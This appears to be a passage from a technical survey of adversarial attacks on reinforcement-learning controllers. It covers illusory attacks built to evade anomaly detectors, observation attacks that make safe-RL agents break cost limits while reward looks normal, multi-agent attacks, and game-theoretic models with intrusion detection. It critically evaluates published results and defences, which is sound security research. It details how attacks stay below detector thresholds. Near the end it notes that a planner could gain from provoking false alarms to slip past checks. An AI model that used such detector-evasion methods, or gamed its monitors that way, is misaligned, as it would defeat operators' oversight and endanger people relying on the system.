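The four test problems were CartPole, Pendulum (swing a pendulum up and hold it there), Hopper (make a one-legged robot hop forward) and HalfCheetah (make a two-legged one run). The planner's detector, which Haider and colleagues published in 2023, learns normal behaviour from unattacked runs and gives each step an anomaly score. Franzmeyer and colleagues fed these scores into a CUSUM rule set to flag 3% of normal runs.

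For comparison, they ran two attacks that limit only the size of each change. One, SA-MDP, uses reinforcement learning to learn what to show the planner. The other, minimum-norm perturbation (MNP), worked only in CartPole. The learned illusory attack had to stay within both the same size limit and its budget for evidence. Each cell in the table below gives the planner's average return and the share of runs that the detector flagged, with the size limit at 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the largest normal observation.

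| Problem | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack (no size limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500; 3.2% | 9; 100% | 11; 3.7% | 30; 3.1% |
| Pendulum | −189; 3.2% | −1,387; 100% | −980; 3.6% | −1,205; 3.0% |
| Hopper | 958; 2.8% | −762; 95.6% | −261; 1.6% | 679; 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595; 3.1% | −1,644; 100% | −241; 0% | 6; 2.9% |

The SA-MDP attack did the most damage in every environment, but the detector flagged it almost every time. The detector flagged the illusory attacks about as often as normal runs, or less often. With the smaller limit of 0.05, it still flagged 76% to 100% of SA-MDP runs, but at most 1.5% of runs with the learned illusory attack. The perfect attack's damage ranged from 29% of the return in Hopper to nearly all of it in HalfCheetah.

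Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the scores for detection by counting the damage in a flagged run as zero, because the planner might have switched to a safe fallback. In Hopper, SA-MDP lowered the return by about 1,720, but 95.6% of its runs were flagged, so the adjusted reduction would be only about 76. The learned illusory attack lowered the return by 1,219, and its adjusted reduction would be about 1,200. On average across the problems, the learned illusory attack had the highest adjusted score.

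The adjustment counts every alarm as having come in time. Under SA-MDP, the pole in CartPole fell after about nine steps, so an alarm would have had to come very early to prevent this.

The low detection rates are also specific to this detector, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε in each problem to suit its sensitivity. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal runs but none under the learned illusory attack, whose observations were apparently more regular than real ones. A hundred normal runs in a row would pass without a false alarm only about 4% of the time, so an operator could treat a long stretch without alarms as a possible sign of attack.

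### Hardening the planner

A planner that can't detect an attack might still act well despite it. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two defences of this kind against the size-limited attacks. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to each observation, so that a small deliberate change has less influence on the planner's choice. Adversarial pretraining, in a version called ATLA, trains the planner together with an attacker that alters the planner's observations.

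The paper reports that smoothing improved the planner's results by 61% at the small size limit and 15% at the large one, while pretraining improved them by 10% and 8%, respectively. The small limit is 0.05 in the appendix but 0.02 in one passage of the main text. Three of the four percentages match the drops in attack score listed in the appendix, where a higher score means more damage. Against SA-MDP, pretraining cut the score from 85 to 75 at the small limit and from 87 to 79 at the large one, and smoothing cut it from 87 to 72 at the large one.

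The figure of 61% is doubtful. At the small limit, smoothing cut SA-MDP's score by 35 points, from 85 to 50. Only MNP's score changed by 61 points, and it rose, from 3 to 64. If those scores are right, the added noise hurt SA-MDP far more than the attack had.

On either reading, both defences failed to prevent most of the damage at the large limit. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that a planner facing large changes has to rely on detection, which illusory attacks are designed to evade. The appendix lists no scores for a hardened planner under an illusory attack, so it is unclear how much hardening would help against one.

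### Human observers

A person watching the system might notice something the detector missed. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed short video clips to ten graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study. The students first watched an introductory video of the normal system, then marked each clip as showing the same system or a different one. They marked as different 34% of the normal clips, 32% of the clips under the illusory attack, 81% under SA-MDP and 83% under MNP.

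The difference between 34% and 32% was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the students could not tell illusory attacks from normal operation. The study was too small to establish this. With roughly a hundred answers for each of these two kinds of clip, the data would be compatible with students marking attacked clips about ten percentage points more often than normal ones, even if every answer were independent.

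The task was also hard for the students. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and the students marked a third of the normal clips as different, so they were partly guessing. An experienced operator who had watched the same machine for months might do much better. The study is better evidence about the size-limited attacks, because untrained people spotted those in a few seconds of video or less.

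### Agents that see through a camera

More recent attacks target planners that work from camera images, and researchers often judge their stealth by how the images look. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks DreamerV3, a learned agent with a world model. The agent condenses the images it has seen into an internal summary, which it updates with each new frame and uses to predict what will happen next. This dilutes the effect of changing any single frame, so an attacker has to keep altering frames to push the summary in a consistent direction.

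CIVA assumes full access to the agent's network and can change each colour value by up to 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. Before the attack, it finds 32 image patterns that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. During the attack, it adds a slowly changing blend of these patterns to every frame. This reduced the reward in a walking task by 26%, compared with 7% when the 32 patterns were random.

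Wang and colleagues measured stealth by the structural similarity between each false image and the true one, which equals 1 if they are identical, and by how much the added pattern changes from one frame to the next. They also compared CIVA with their own adaptation of the illusory attack, using five runs per attack.

| Task | Reward without attack | Reward under CIVA | Reward under adapted illusory attack | Similarity, CIVA | Similarity, adapted illusory attack |
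|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 952 | 704 | 795 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Pong | 21 | 3 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | 10.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

CIVA did more damage in all three tasks than an adaptation of the attack that Franzmeyer and colleagues defined. The comparison is weak evidence about the original attack, because the adaptation drops the divergence between histories and penalises the distance between each false image and a predicted clean one. Wang and colleagues also ran no detector, so it is unknown how often one would have flagged either attack.

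Similarity to the true image is a questionable measure of stealth because the planner never receives the true image. A perfect illusory attack on a camera could show the pole leaning the wrong way without giving the planner any evidence of an attack. Measuring frame-to-frame change can miss visible attacks, because a fixed pattern over every frame gets the best possible score, zero, even if anyone looking at the screen would see it.

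### Deceiving one member of a team

In a team of agents, an attacker can also hide by deceiving only one member at a time. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to choose one agent and a harmful action for it at each step, then alter that agent's observation to induce the action. The attacker can see what the agents observe and do but not their networks, so it trains imitations of the networks and uses them to compute the alteration. During training, it can also override the agents' actions, which is a large advantage.

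In two football scenarios and two small StarCraft battles, the attack cut the team's win rate from 100% to zero. In two StarCraft battles with much larger teams, it cut the win rate from 100% to 22% and from 94% to 28%. Adversarial training barely helped, as teams trained that way still won no games in the four smaller scenarios and won only 24% and 29% of the large battles.

Chen and colleagues measured stealth in two ways. The first was the largest change to any single number in an observation, which averaged between 0.10 and 0.19 for their attack, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for an attack that adds random changes to every agent's observations. The second was the F1 score of a detector that predicts each agent's actions and looks for abnormal ones. F1 combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector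 scored between 0.36 and 0.71 against their attack, and higher against each of the four rival attacks in every environment.

The attack was thus harder to detect than its rivals, but it was far from invisible. A detector could reach the F1 score of 0.71 by catching 71% of attacks with 71% of its alarms correct. The score also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If half the data came from attacks, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. Chen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, which an operator would need to judge whether the detector is usable. The two lowest scores, 0.36 and 0.39, came from the large StarCraft battles, where the team under attack still won about a quarter of the time.

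## Why can a policy trained for safety break its limits while its reward looks normal?

In many tasks, a planner would earn more by ignoring its safety limit, so an attack that makes it break the limit can leave its return unchanged or even raise it. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why this happens and presents attacks on observations that exploit it.

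### Constrained MDPs and tempting policies

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function c(s, a, s′), which charges between 0 and a maximum C at each step, and a limit κ on the expected total. Each policy π then has two values, both discounted sums averaged over runs:

V_r(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ r_t ]  and  V_c(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ c_t ]

A policy is safe if V_c(π) ≤ κ, and the planner looks for the safe policy with the highest V_r.

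In Car-Run, one of the test tasks, a simulated car earns reward for the distance it covers along a corridor, so it could earn more by speeding. It incurs a cost whenever it leaves the corridor or exceeds a speed limit. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy breaks the safety limits, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one.

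By definition, no safe policy earns a higher return than the best safe policy. If a planner follows that policy, an attacker can therefore push it over the limit by raising its return. The argument fails in tasks without tempting policies, such as a delivery where the fastest route is also the safest. Liu and colleagues leave those tasks out because ordinary reinforcement learning can solve them without a cost function.

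They also prove that the best safe policy in a tempting task has an average cost exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, a safe policy costs 2, and a tempting policy earns a higher return but costs 20. If the planner followed the tempting policy with probability 1/6 in each run and the safe one otherwise, its average cost would be 1/6 × 20 + 5/6 × 2 = 5. This mixture would stay within the limit and earn a higher average return than the policy that costs 2, so that policy can't be the best safe one. Because the best safe policy is already at the limit, any attack that raises its cost breaks the limit.

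The proof assumes that policies can choose at random between whole behaviours, and it concerns averages. In the example, one run in six has a cost of 20 even without an attacker, yet the policy counts as safe.

Liu and colleagues trained the planners in the tests with a cost limit of 5, and without an attack their average costs ranged from 0 to 4.6, so they were not on this boundary. The attacks also worked on planners whose costs were far below the limit, so the boundary result cannot be the whole explanation.

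### Two attacks and their results

Both attacks may change each number in an observation by at most ε. The maximum-reward attack shows the planner a false observation s̃, close to the true state s, that maximises

E [ Q_r(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(· | s̃)

Here Q_r is the expected future reward under the planner's normal policy. The formula uses the true state s because the action takes effect there. The maximum-cost attack replaces Q_r with Q_c, the expected future safety cost. The attacker needs the planner's policy network and estimates of Q_r or Q_c. It follows their gradients to a suitable s̃ in up to 200 small steps, which takes less than 10 milliseconds.

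Older attacks that try to lower the return can fail to cause violations. When Liu and colleagues minimised the reward in Car-Run, the return fell by about 65, but the safety cost stayed at zero because the car slowed down and did not break the speed limit.

The tests used a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" in two tasks each, Run (the corridor task) and Circle. In Circle, the robot earns the most reward by following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The planners learned with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that maximises V_r − λ(V_c − κ) and raises the penalty weight λ while the safety cost V_c is over the limit κ. Each table cell gives the average return and then the average safety cost per episode.

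| Task | No attack | Maximum-reward attack | Maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561; 0.2 | 625; 184 | 625; 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346; 0.0 | 359; 79 | 340; 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703; 1.3 | 714; 121 | 693; 66 |
| Car-Circle | 447; 1.3 | 296; 89 | 248; 39 |
| Drone-Circle | 707; 4.6 | 122; 20 | 153; 24 |
| Ant-Circle | 187; 4.5 | 232; 81 | 186; 67 |

Car-Run episodes last 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car was breaking a limit for most of the episode. The car's return still rose by 11%. In four of the six tasks, the maximum-reward attack raised the return while raising the cost to at least fifteen times its limit.

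In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the same attack cut the return by 34% and 83%, which an operator would notice. A perfect maximum-reward attacker could never lower the return, because it could always leave the observations unchanged. The tested attack only approximates this attacker, because it uses a learned estimate of Q_r and chooses each false observation as if the planner would receive true observations from the next step on.

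### Why steady reward does not imply statistical stealth

Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the return does not fall. They argue that operators usually set only a lower limit on performance, since a vehicle that arrives early seldom causes concern. But the normal return in Car-Run was 561, with a standard deviation of about 1, so a return of 625 is almost 60 standard deviations above normal. An operator who also checked for unusually high returns would catch the attack in a single episode.

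Statistical stealth is a much stronger requirement than a normal-looking return, because the whole history of a run has to look normal. The return is a single number calculated from that history. The KL divergence between the distributions of returns with and without an attack therefore can't exceed the divergence between the distributions of histories, but it can be far smaller.

For example, suppose a robot can take a permitted or a forbidden corridor and earns 10 either way. Normally it takes the forbidden one in 1% of runs, and under attack in half of them. The returns are identical and their divergence is zero. For the choice of corridor, the divergence is

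0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.6

nats per run. An observer who records the corridor and suspects exactly this attack reaches odds of twenty to one after about two runs.

The false observations may also reveal the attack, because both attacks limit only the size of each change. Franzmeyer and colleagues' detector caught most runs under attacks of that kind, but Liu and colleagues did not run such a detector, so nobody knows how often one would have flagged their attacks.

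Keeping the reward normal still helps an attack avoid detection when the operator can monitor little else. Liu and colleagues point out that speed and distance to the goal are easy to measure continuously, whereas some safety signals, such as a collision sensor's, appear only once the harm is done.

### A bound on the damage

Liu and colleagues also bound the damage from one false observation. If the attacker alters what the planner sees in state s and then stops, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

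2Lε ( p C + γC / (1 − γ) )

L measures how sharply the planner's action probabilities can change with its observation, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. Liu and colleagues conclude from the term with p that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states.

The bound gives that advice little support. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.1 × (0.1 + 99) = 9.91. The term with p contributes only 0.01, so a planner that stayed far enough from danger to make p zero would lower the bound only to 9.90. Nearly all of the bound comes from the second term, which allows for the maximum cost at every later step, however cautious the policy is. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which roughly doubles that term.

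For an attack that lasts the whole episode, the bound is

κ + 2LεC ( 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ) ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

where p is now the highest value in any state. The same numbers give about 20,600 above the limit κ, although a planner that incurred the maximum cost at every step would have a discounted total of only 100. The bound rules anything out only when Lε is below about 0.0025, one-twentieth of the value used here. It does show that a policy whose actions change slowly with its observations is harder to exploit. Keeping a distance from danger may help too, but the case for that has to come from experiments.

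### Training against the attack

Liu and colleagues propose adversarial training as a defence. The planner trains on false observations from one of the two attacks and learns to keep its cost within the limit despite them. The changes to the observations get larger during training, because a strong attacker at the start would keep the planner from exploring.

The next table shows planners trained against the maximum-reward attack.

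| Task | Return without attack, standard planner | Return without attack, trained planner | Trained planner's cost, maximum-reward attack | Trained planner's cost, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 498 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 226 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 596 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 275 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 358 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
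| Ant-Circle | 187 | 123 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Training greatly reduced the costs, though in three tasks one of the two attacks still pushed the planner slightly over its cost limit of 5. The planner also lost between 11% and 49% of its normal return. In Car-Run, the attack raised the trained planner's return from 498 to 552 without causing violations, because the planner had been more cautious than the limit required.

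In theory, if training keeps a planner within its limit under the maximum-cost attack, the planner stays within the limit under every attack with the same ε, because none can cause a higher cost. But the tested attack does not always find the highest possible cost. In Drone-Circle, a planner trained against it had a cost of 0.9 under that attack but 11.2 under the maximum-reward attack. Planners trained this way exceeded the limit under the maximum-reward attack in five of the six tasks.

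Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) later found a similar gap in *TCRL*, using an attack whose changes are linked over time. Each change can differ from the last only by a limited amount, and that limit loosens as the attack goes on. Planners trained against the maximum-cost attack did well in two tasks with a car, where their costs stayed below 3. But with a rolling ball, switching from the maximum-cost attack to the linked attack raised their costs from 8.6 to 25.3 in Circle and from 4.6 to 29.3 in Run.

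Xu and colleagues' own defence estimates the highest cost any allowed change could produce, and trains the planner to keep that estimate within the limit. It also restricts patterns in the rewards that an attacker could learn from. Each defence did best against the attack it was designed to resist. Under the linked attack, the costs of Xu and colleagues' defence were 3.8 and 1.6 in the two ball tasks. Under the maximum-cost attack they were 15.6 and 6.6, higher than those of the planners trained against that attack.

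### Attacks built from recordings of safe behaviour

Liu and colleagues' attacker needs access to the planner's internals. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that cannot inspect or query the planner's network or see its safety costs. This attacker has only 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour, but it also needs a copy of the task environment, including the task reward, to train its own planner before the attack. During the attack, it can read and alter the target planner's observations.

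The attacker learns three models:

- A danger score separates states in the recordings from states that the attacker's own planner reaches in practice. It has no access to the true safety rules.
- A dynamics model, fitted to the recordings, predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.
- The attacker's own planner stands in for the real one.

At each step, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation that would make its stand-in planner choose an action leading to a high danger score. It then shows the altered observation to the real planner and relies on both planners reacting the same way.

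Fan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks with three size limits each. The attack caused a higher safety cost than every other attack with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions. Those other attacks were forms of random noise, so they should have been easy to beat, yet noise did more damage in the remaining three conditions. More impressively, the attack also beat the maximum-reward and maximum-cost attacks in seven conditions, even though those attacks could use the planner's own estimates of reward and cost.

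The attack's advantage over noise was less consistent in a wider test on independently trained planners. The attack beat noise in 19 of 33 conditions using recordings of the target, and in 25 of 33 using recordings of a different planner doing the same task. Keeping one planner's recordings secret therefore gives little protection if recordings of a similar planner are public.

How normal the reward looked depended on the task. In a driving simulator where the only cost is for speeding, the average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 at the largest size limit, while the return fell by only 4%. In Drone-Run, the cost reached 256 in an episode of at most 300 steps, but an operator would have seen the planner's return drop by at least 15%, from 1,137 without an attack to 964 or less under attack. Fan and colleagues still cite this task as another case of reward masking danger, though, because the return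 rose from 829 to 964 as the attack got stronger.

The total cost can also mislead. In Drone-Circle, stronger attacks caused as many as 94% of episodes to end early. Violations per step kept rising, but the total cost fell because the drone had less time to accumulate it.

Fan and colleagues then tried the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its planner receives 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, plus the speed and turning rate, and the attacker altered these numbers directly. This corresponds to an attacker inside the robot's perception software rather than one who fools the camera from outside. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 drives. Two rival attacks that used the same stand-in planner forced it off in 10 of 25 drives, and it never left the track in 20 drives without an attack or in 5 with random noise. The trial is good evidence that the attack can do physical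 harm but no evidence that it is stealthy, because leaving the track ends the drive and takes 10 points off the planner's reward.

### Which defences helped

Fan and colleagues attacked the hardened planners that Liu and colleagues had released. Some had been trained adversarially and others with smoothing, which penalises a planner for changing its action probabilities when an attack alters its observation. The table gives the average safety cost at ε = 0.10.

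| Planner | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothed, changes that most alter the action | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothed, maximum-cost changes | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
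| Smoothed, maximum-reward changes | 31.3 | 13.8 | Planner failed the task |

Adversarial training gave modest protection at best and made matters worse in Drone-Run. Smoothing lowered the cost in every task where the planner still worked, but in Drone-Run it also cut the return without an attack from 1,137 to 553.

Liu and colleagues had found the reverse. In their Car-Circle tests, planners smoothed with maximum-cost changes still had a cost of 88 under the maximum-reward attack, while adversarial training brought the cost below 10. Part of the difference may come from ε, which Fan and colleagues set for these tasks at two to four times the value Liu and colleagues list for training. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained planner per table entry. Neither defence has held up against both kinds of attack.

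Adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings before their release was an unreliable defence. In Drone-Circle, it reduced the damage but also made the recordings much less useful for training a legitimate planner. In Drone-Run, it sometimes made the attack stronger, by as much as 25 times.

Driving more slowly worked better. A different learning method produced slower Car-Run planners, which had no violations at ε = 0.10 or below, even when the attacker could use their gradients. At ε = 0.20 their costs were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard planner. Their return was 7% to 15% lower. These experiments support keeping a distance from danger, whereas the one-step bound does not.

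### Teams with shared limits

When an attack deceives only some of the agents in a team, the others may compensate. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) presents an attack that takes this into account. The attacker chooses harmful actions for the deceived agents, assuming the others will respond in the way that best limits the damage. It then finds small changes to the deceived agents' observations that lead them to take those actions. The attacker has full access to the policies and the reward and cost estimates.

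In the main test, six agents control two robot hands that must turn objects without bending one finger too far. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained with four learning methods. The table shows the return and safety cost when the attacker deceived three of the six agents.

| Learning method | No attack | Random noise | Maximum-cost attack | Zhu and colleagues' cost-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
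| MACPO | 526; 66 | 497; 129 | 528; 123 | 538; 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619; 0 | 597; 0 | 624; 19 | 627; 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633; 7 | 610; 8 | 630; 21 | 635; 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543; 27 | 502; 47 | 547; 42 | 552; 47 |

The new targeted attack raised the cost by 6% to 26% more than the maximum-cost attack did. In two of the four teams, random noise was as harmful as either attack, but it lowered the return by 5% to 8%. The targeted attack kept the average return within 12 points of normal, which is small compared with the standard deviation of at least 37 between episodes. So the reward looks normal here, even to an operator who checks for unusually high values.

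Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the extra cost from one altered step. The bound grows with the square of the number of deceived agents. Deceiving more agents makes a change in the team's joint action more likely and increases the harm it can do. When the number of deceived agents rose from one to three, the measured extra cost grew by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.2, compared with a factor of nine for the bound.

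Zhu and colleagues suggest a defence: monitoring the safety cost alongside the reward and comparing it with the cost that the team's own estimates predict. They have not tested this, and it can work only if the cost comes from a measurement the attacker can't alter. For example, a car would record no speeding violations if it calculated them from a forged speed reading.

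## How can planner and attacker be put into one game?

Planners trained against one attack often fail against another. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore treat the attacker as a second player who may alter the planner's actions in any way, and look for the strategy that gives the planner the best worst-case outcome. The attacker's only restraint is the intrusion detection system (IDS), which they include in the game's winning condition.

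### One round of the game

A stochastic game is an MDP with two players. Each round of this game has three moves: the planner orders a direction, the attacker sees the order and either passes it on or replaces it, and chance determines where the robot goes. Every state belongs to the planner, the attacker or chance. On the seven-by-nine grid, the planner moves in 63 states, one for each cell. The attacker moves in 252 states, one for each combination of cell and order. Chance moves in 1,008 states, one for each combination of cell, original order and order the attacker sends on.

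A round carries the label "attack" if the attacker changed the order, and "anomaly" if the robot did not move in the direction the planner ordered. Either can occur without the other. An unaltered order leads to an anomaly one time in five, because the robot slips. If the attacker changes North to East, the robot slips north one time in ten, so the attack causes an anomaly nine times in ten.

The planner wants a strategy μ that solves

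max over μ of min over ν of Pr( φ | μ, ν )

where ν is the attacker's strategy and φ is the condition for winning. Suppose a short route succeeds in 99% of undisturbed runs but in only 40% under the worst attack, and a detour succeeds in 95% and 90%. The planner takes the detour, and gives up four percentage points whenever no attacker is present.

Both players see the true state. If the attacker could also forge the planner's observations, the game would have hidden information and need a different model. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) proposes one such model. The attacker also knows the planner's strategy and the IDS, but the planner cannot learn that an order was changed until the IDS raises an alarm.

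### What the attacker gains by moving second

Bozkurt and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work on designing planners that optimally resist attacks on their actions in uncertain environments. Niu and Clark (2019) had already studied a similar problem in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*. They too used a stochastic game against an attacker who tampers with the controls, but their method needs a model of the system and their attacker does not have to hide. In their game, the players choose simultaneously, so the attacker knows the planner's strategy but not its next action.

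A small game shows how much this matters. A robot advances one cell if the planner and the attacker both choose "move" or both choose "stay", and otherwise it remains where it is. If they choose simultaneously, the planner can toss a coin, and the robot then advances half the time whatever the attacker does. If the attacker sees the planner's choice first, it always picks the opposite and the robot never advances. (Niu and Clark's own version has the robot remain in place when both choose "stay". An attacker could then block it by always staying, so the coin would not help.)

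The planner in the turn-based game loses nothing by acting predictably, because randomising doesn't help against an attacker who sees each action. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates the underlying theorem that, in turn-based games of this type, both players have optimal strategies that never randomise, and the planner's best guaranteed chance of winning plus the attacker's add up to one. The attacker therefore benefits from seeing each action, but one who also knows the planner's optimal strategy can't do better than one who has to commit to a strategy first.

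The theorem applies to tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL) once the state also records how far the task has progressed. The attacker does not need to randomise either. Randomising helped in Russo and Proutiere's problem because the attacker there had to keep its average evidence below a limit, whereas here each run either satisfies the detection rule or does not.

### A language for tasks

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, which in theory never ends. It combines labels, such as "the robot is at the charger", using the logical operators ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) and operators about time.

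| Formula | Meaning | A robot task |
|---|---|---|
| ○ φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | Be at the charger after the next move |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step, and φ at every step before it | Stay in the corridor until you reach the door |
| ◇ φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | Reach the charger |
| □ φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | Never enter the danger zone |
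| □◇ φ | φ holds again and again, without end | Keep returning to the gate |
| ◇□ φ | From some step on, φ always holds | Settle in the safe region for good |

Nesting the operators puts tasks in order. "Go to the entrance and then to the workspace" becomes ◇(entrance ∧ ◇ workspace). A robot that passes through the workspace on its way to the entrance still satisfies this formula if it returns to the workspace afterwards.

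An attacker can change which plan is best for a formula. *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a charger and stay there, written ◇□ charging. The robot is certain to arrive if it keeps taking the first of two routes, but an adversary can move it to a workspace every time it returns, so its worst-case chance of success is zero. The second route leaves the robot stuck at the charger with probability 0.1. Getting stuck is normally a fault, but here it makes the second route better because the adversary can't move a stuck robot.

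An LTL task is either satisfied or not, so breaking a constraint once counts the same as breaking it many times. For tasks whose constraint cannot be guaranteed, Niu and Clark's planner first maximises the probability of completing the rest of the task, then minimises how often it breaks the constraint. This objective is closer to the safety costs of constrained MDPs.

### Task done or attacker detected

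The simplest winning condition for the planner is

φ_WIN = φ_IDS ∨ φ_TASK

The planner wins if the IDS detects the attacker or the robot completes its task. The attacker wins only if it stays undetected and keeps the robot from completing the task. If the planner can complete the task whatever the attacker does, it doesn't need the IDS to win.

The formula for the IDS needs a version of "eventually" with a deadline. Let ◇≤k φ mean that φ holds now or within the next k steps. (The definition that Bozkurt and colleagues print leaves out "now", but their explanations of the formulas require it.) A window-based alarm is then

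φ_ALARM = ◇( anomaly ∧ ○ ◇≤m anomaly )

It is true if an anomaly occurs and another follows within the next m + 1 steps. With m = 0, the two must be consecutive. Further nesting gives rules that tolerate more anomalies. Any usable rule must be of the "eventually" type, because an IDS has to decide after finitely many steps.

An alarm can't count as detection, because slips alone will eventually set it off. If it did count, the planner would be certain to win an endless run even if the attacker did nothing, whether or not the robot ever finished its task.

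Bozkurt and colleagues therefore add an inspection. After an alarm, the system goes on high alert for n + 1 steps and checks the places where an attacker could have interfered. If it finds nothing, it returns to normal. They assume that this inspection catches any attack made while it lasts:

φ_IDS = ◇( anomaly ∧ ○ ◇≤m ( anomaly ∧ ○ ◇≤n attack ) )

A false alarm alone is no longer enough to win the game, because this formula also requires a real attack during the high alert. In the paper's tests, m = 0 and n = 1, so two anomalies in a row put the system on high alert for the next two steps.

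### How often false alarms occur

The cost of inspections depends on how often slips set off the alarm. Under the four-step rule, a robot that slips one time in ten gets through a window without a slip with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and with exactly one slip with probability 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.2916. That leaves

1 − 0.6561 − 0.2916 = 0.0523

for two or more, which set off the alarm.

The windows overlap, and two slips in a row fall within three successive windows, so the windows that raise an alarm come in clusters with long gaps between them. The first false alarm therefore comes later, on average, than the 1/0.0523, or about 19, windows it would take if the windows were independent.

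The average wait is easier to find by following the slips. The first slip comes after 10 steps on average. Another follows within the next three steps with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and then the alarm goes off. If it does not, the same chance applies to the next slip. The alarm therefore needs 1/0.271, or about 3.7, further slips on average, and they come 10 steps apart on average:

10 + 10 / 0.271 ≈ 47 steps

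The robot in the tests slips with probability 0.2, and the alarm rule requires two anomalies in a row. By the same reasoning, the first false alarm comes after 5 + 5/0.2 = 30 steps on average. Without any attack, the robot would spend about 7% of its time on high alert.

### Finishing the task after detection

Under the current formula, the planner wins as soon as the IDS detects an attack, even if that attack has already pushed the robot into the danger zone. This is reasonable in what Bozkurt and colleagues call Case I, where the attacker puts staying hidden above everything else. In Case II, the attacker accepts detection if the attack is likely enough to make the task fail permanently.

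Suppose the system is on high alert and the robot is next to the danger zone. The attacker can replace the order with one that points into the zone, and the robot then enters it with probability 0.8. In Case I the attacker gains nothing from this, because the planner wins wherever the robot ends up. In Case II the planner then wins with probability at most 0.2. So on high alert, a planner facing a Case I attacker can move the robot past the zone with only the robot's own slips as a risk, but one facing a Case II attacker still has to keep the robot away.

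The attacker won't always attack, because a detected attack ends its part in the game. Attacking is worthwhile only if it leaves the planner with a lower chance of success than waiting would. For example, a detected attack when the planner is far from any danger only removes the attacker from the game.

To turn Case I into Case II, Bozkurt and colleagues replace "attack" in the formula with "attack ∧ ○◇ attack":

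φ_IDS = ◇( anomaly ∧ ○ ◇≤m ( anomaly ∧ ○ ◇≤n ( attack ∧ ○◇ attack ) ) )

Detection now counts as a win for the planner only if the attacker attacks again later. In a sense this allows the attacker one detected attack without penalty, but its purpose is to represent an attacker whom the operator removes on detection. An LTL formula can't remove a player from the game, but it can make any further attack by that player a losing move. An attacker who still has a chance of winning therefore never attacks again after being detected. In Bozkurt and colleagues' slides on the work, being eliminated is equivalent to not attacking again after a detected attack.

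Since the second attack never comes, φ_IDS remains false, and the planner can win only by completing φ_TASK. As intended, a robot that is already in a forbidden cell has lost, and a robot that is still safe has to finish its task without an opponent. In practice, the IDS does not have to stay on high alert forever to spot the second attack, even though the formula seems to require it, because the operator has already removed the attacker.

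Any run that satisfies the Case II formula also satisfies the Case I formula. A strategy that guarantees some probability of winning against the bolder attacker therefore guarantees at least that probability against the cautious one.

### Who profits from a false alarm

The winning condition doesn't penalize inspections. As Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge, this gives the planner a reason to provoke false alarms. It could keep the robot where it slips most, wait for the alarm, and then cross a dangerous stretch during the high alert, while the attacker holds back.

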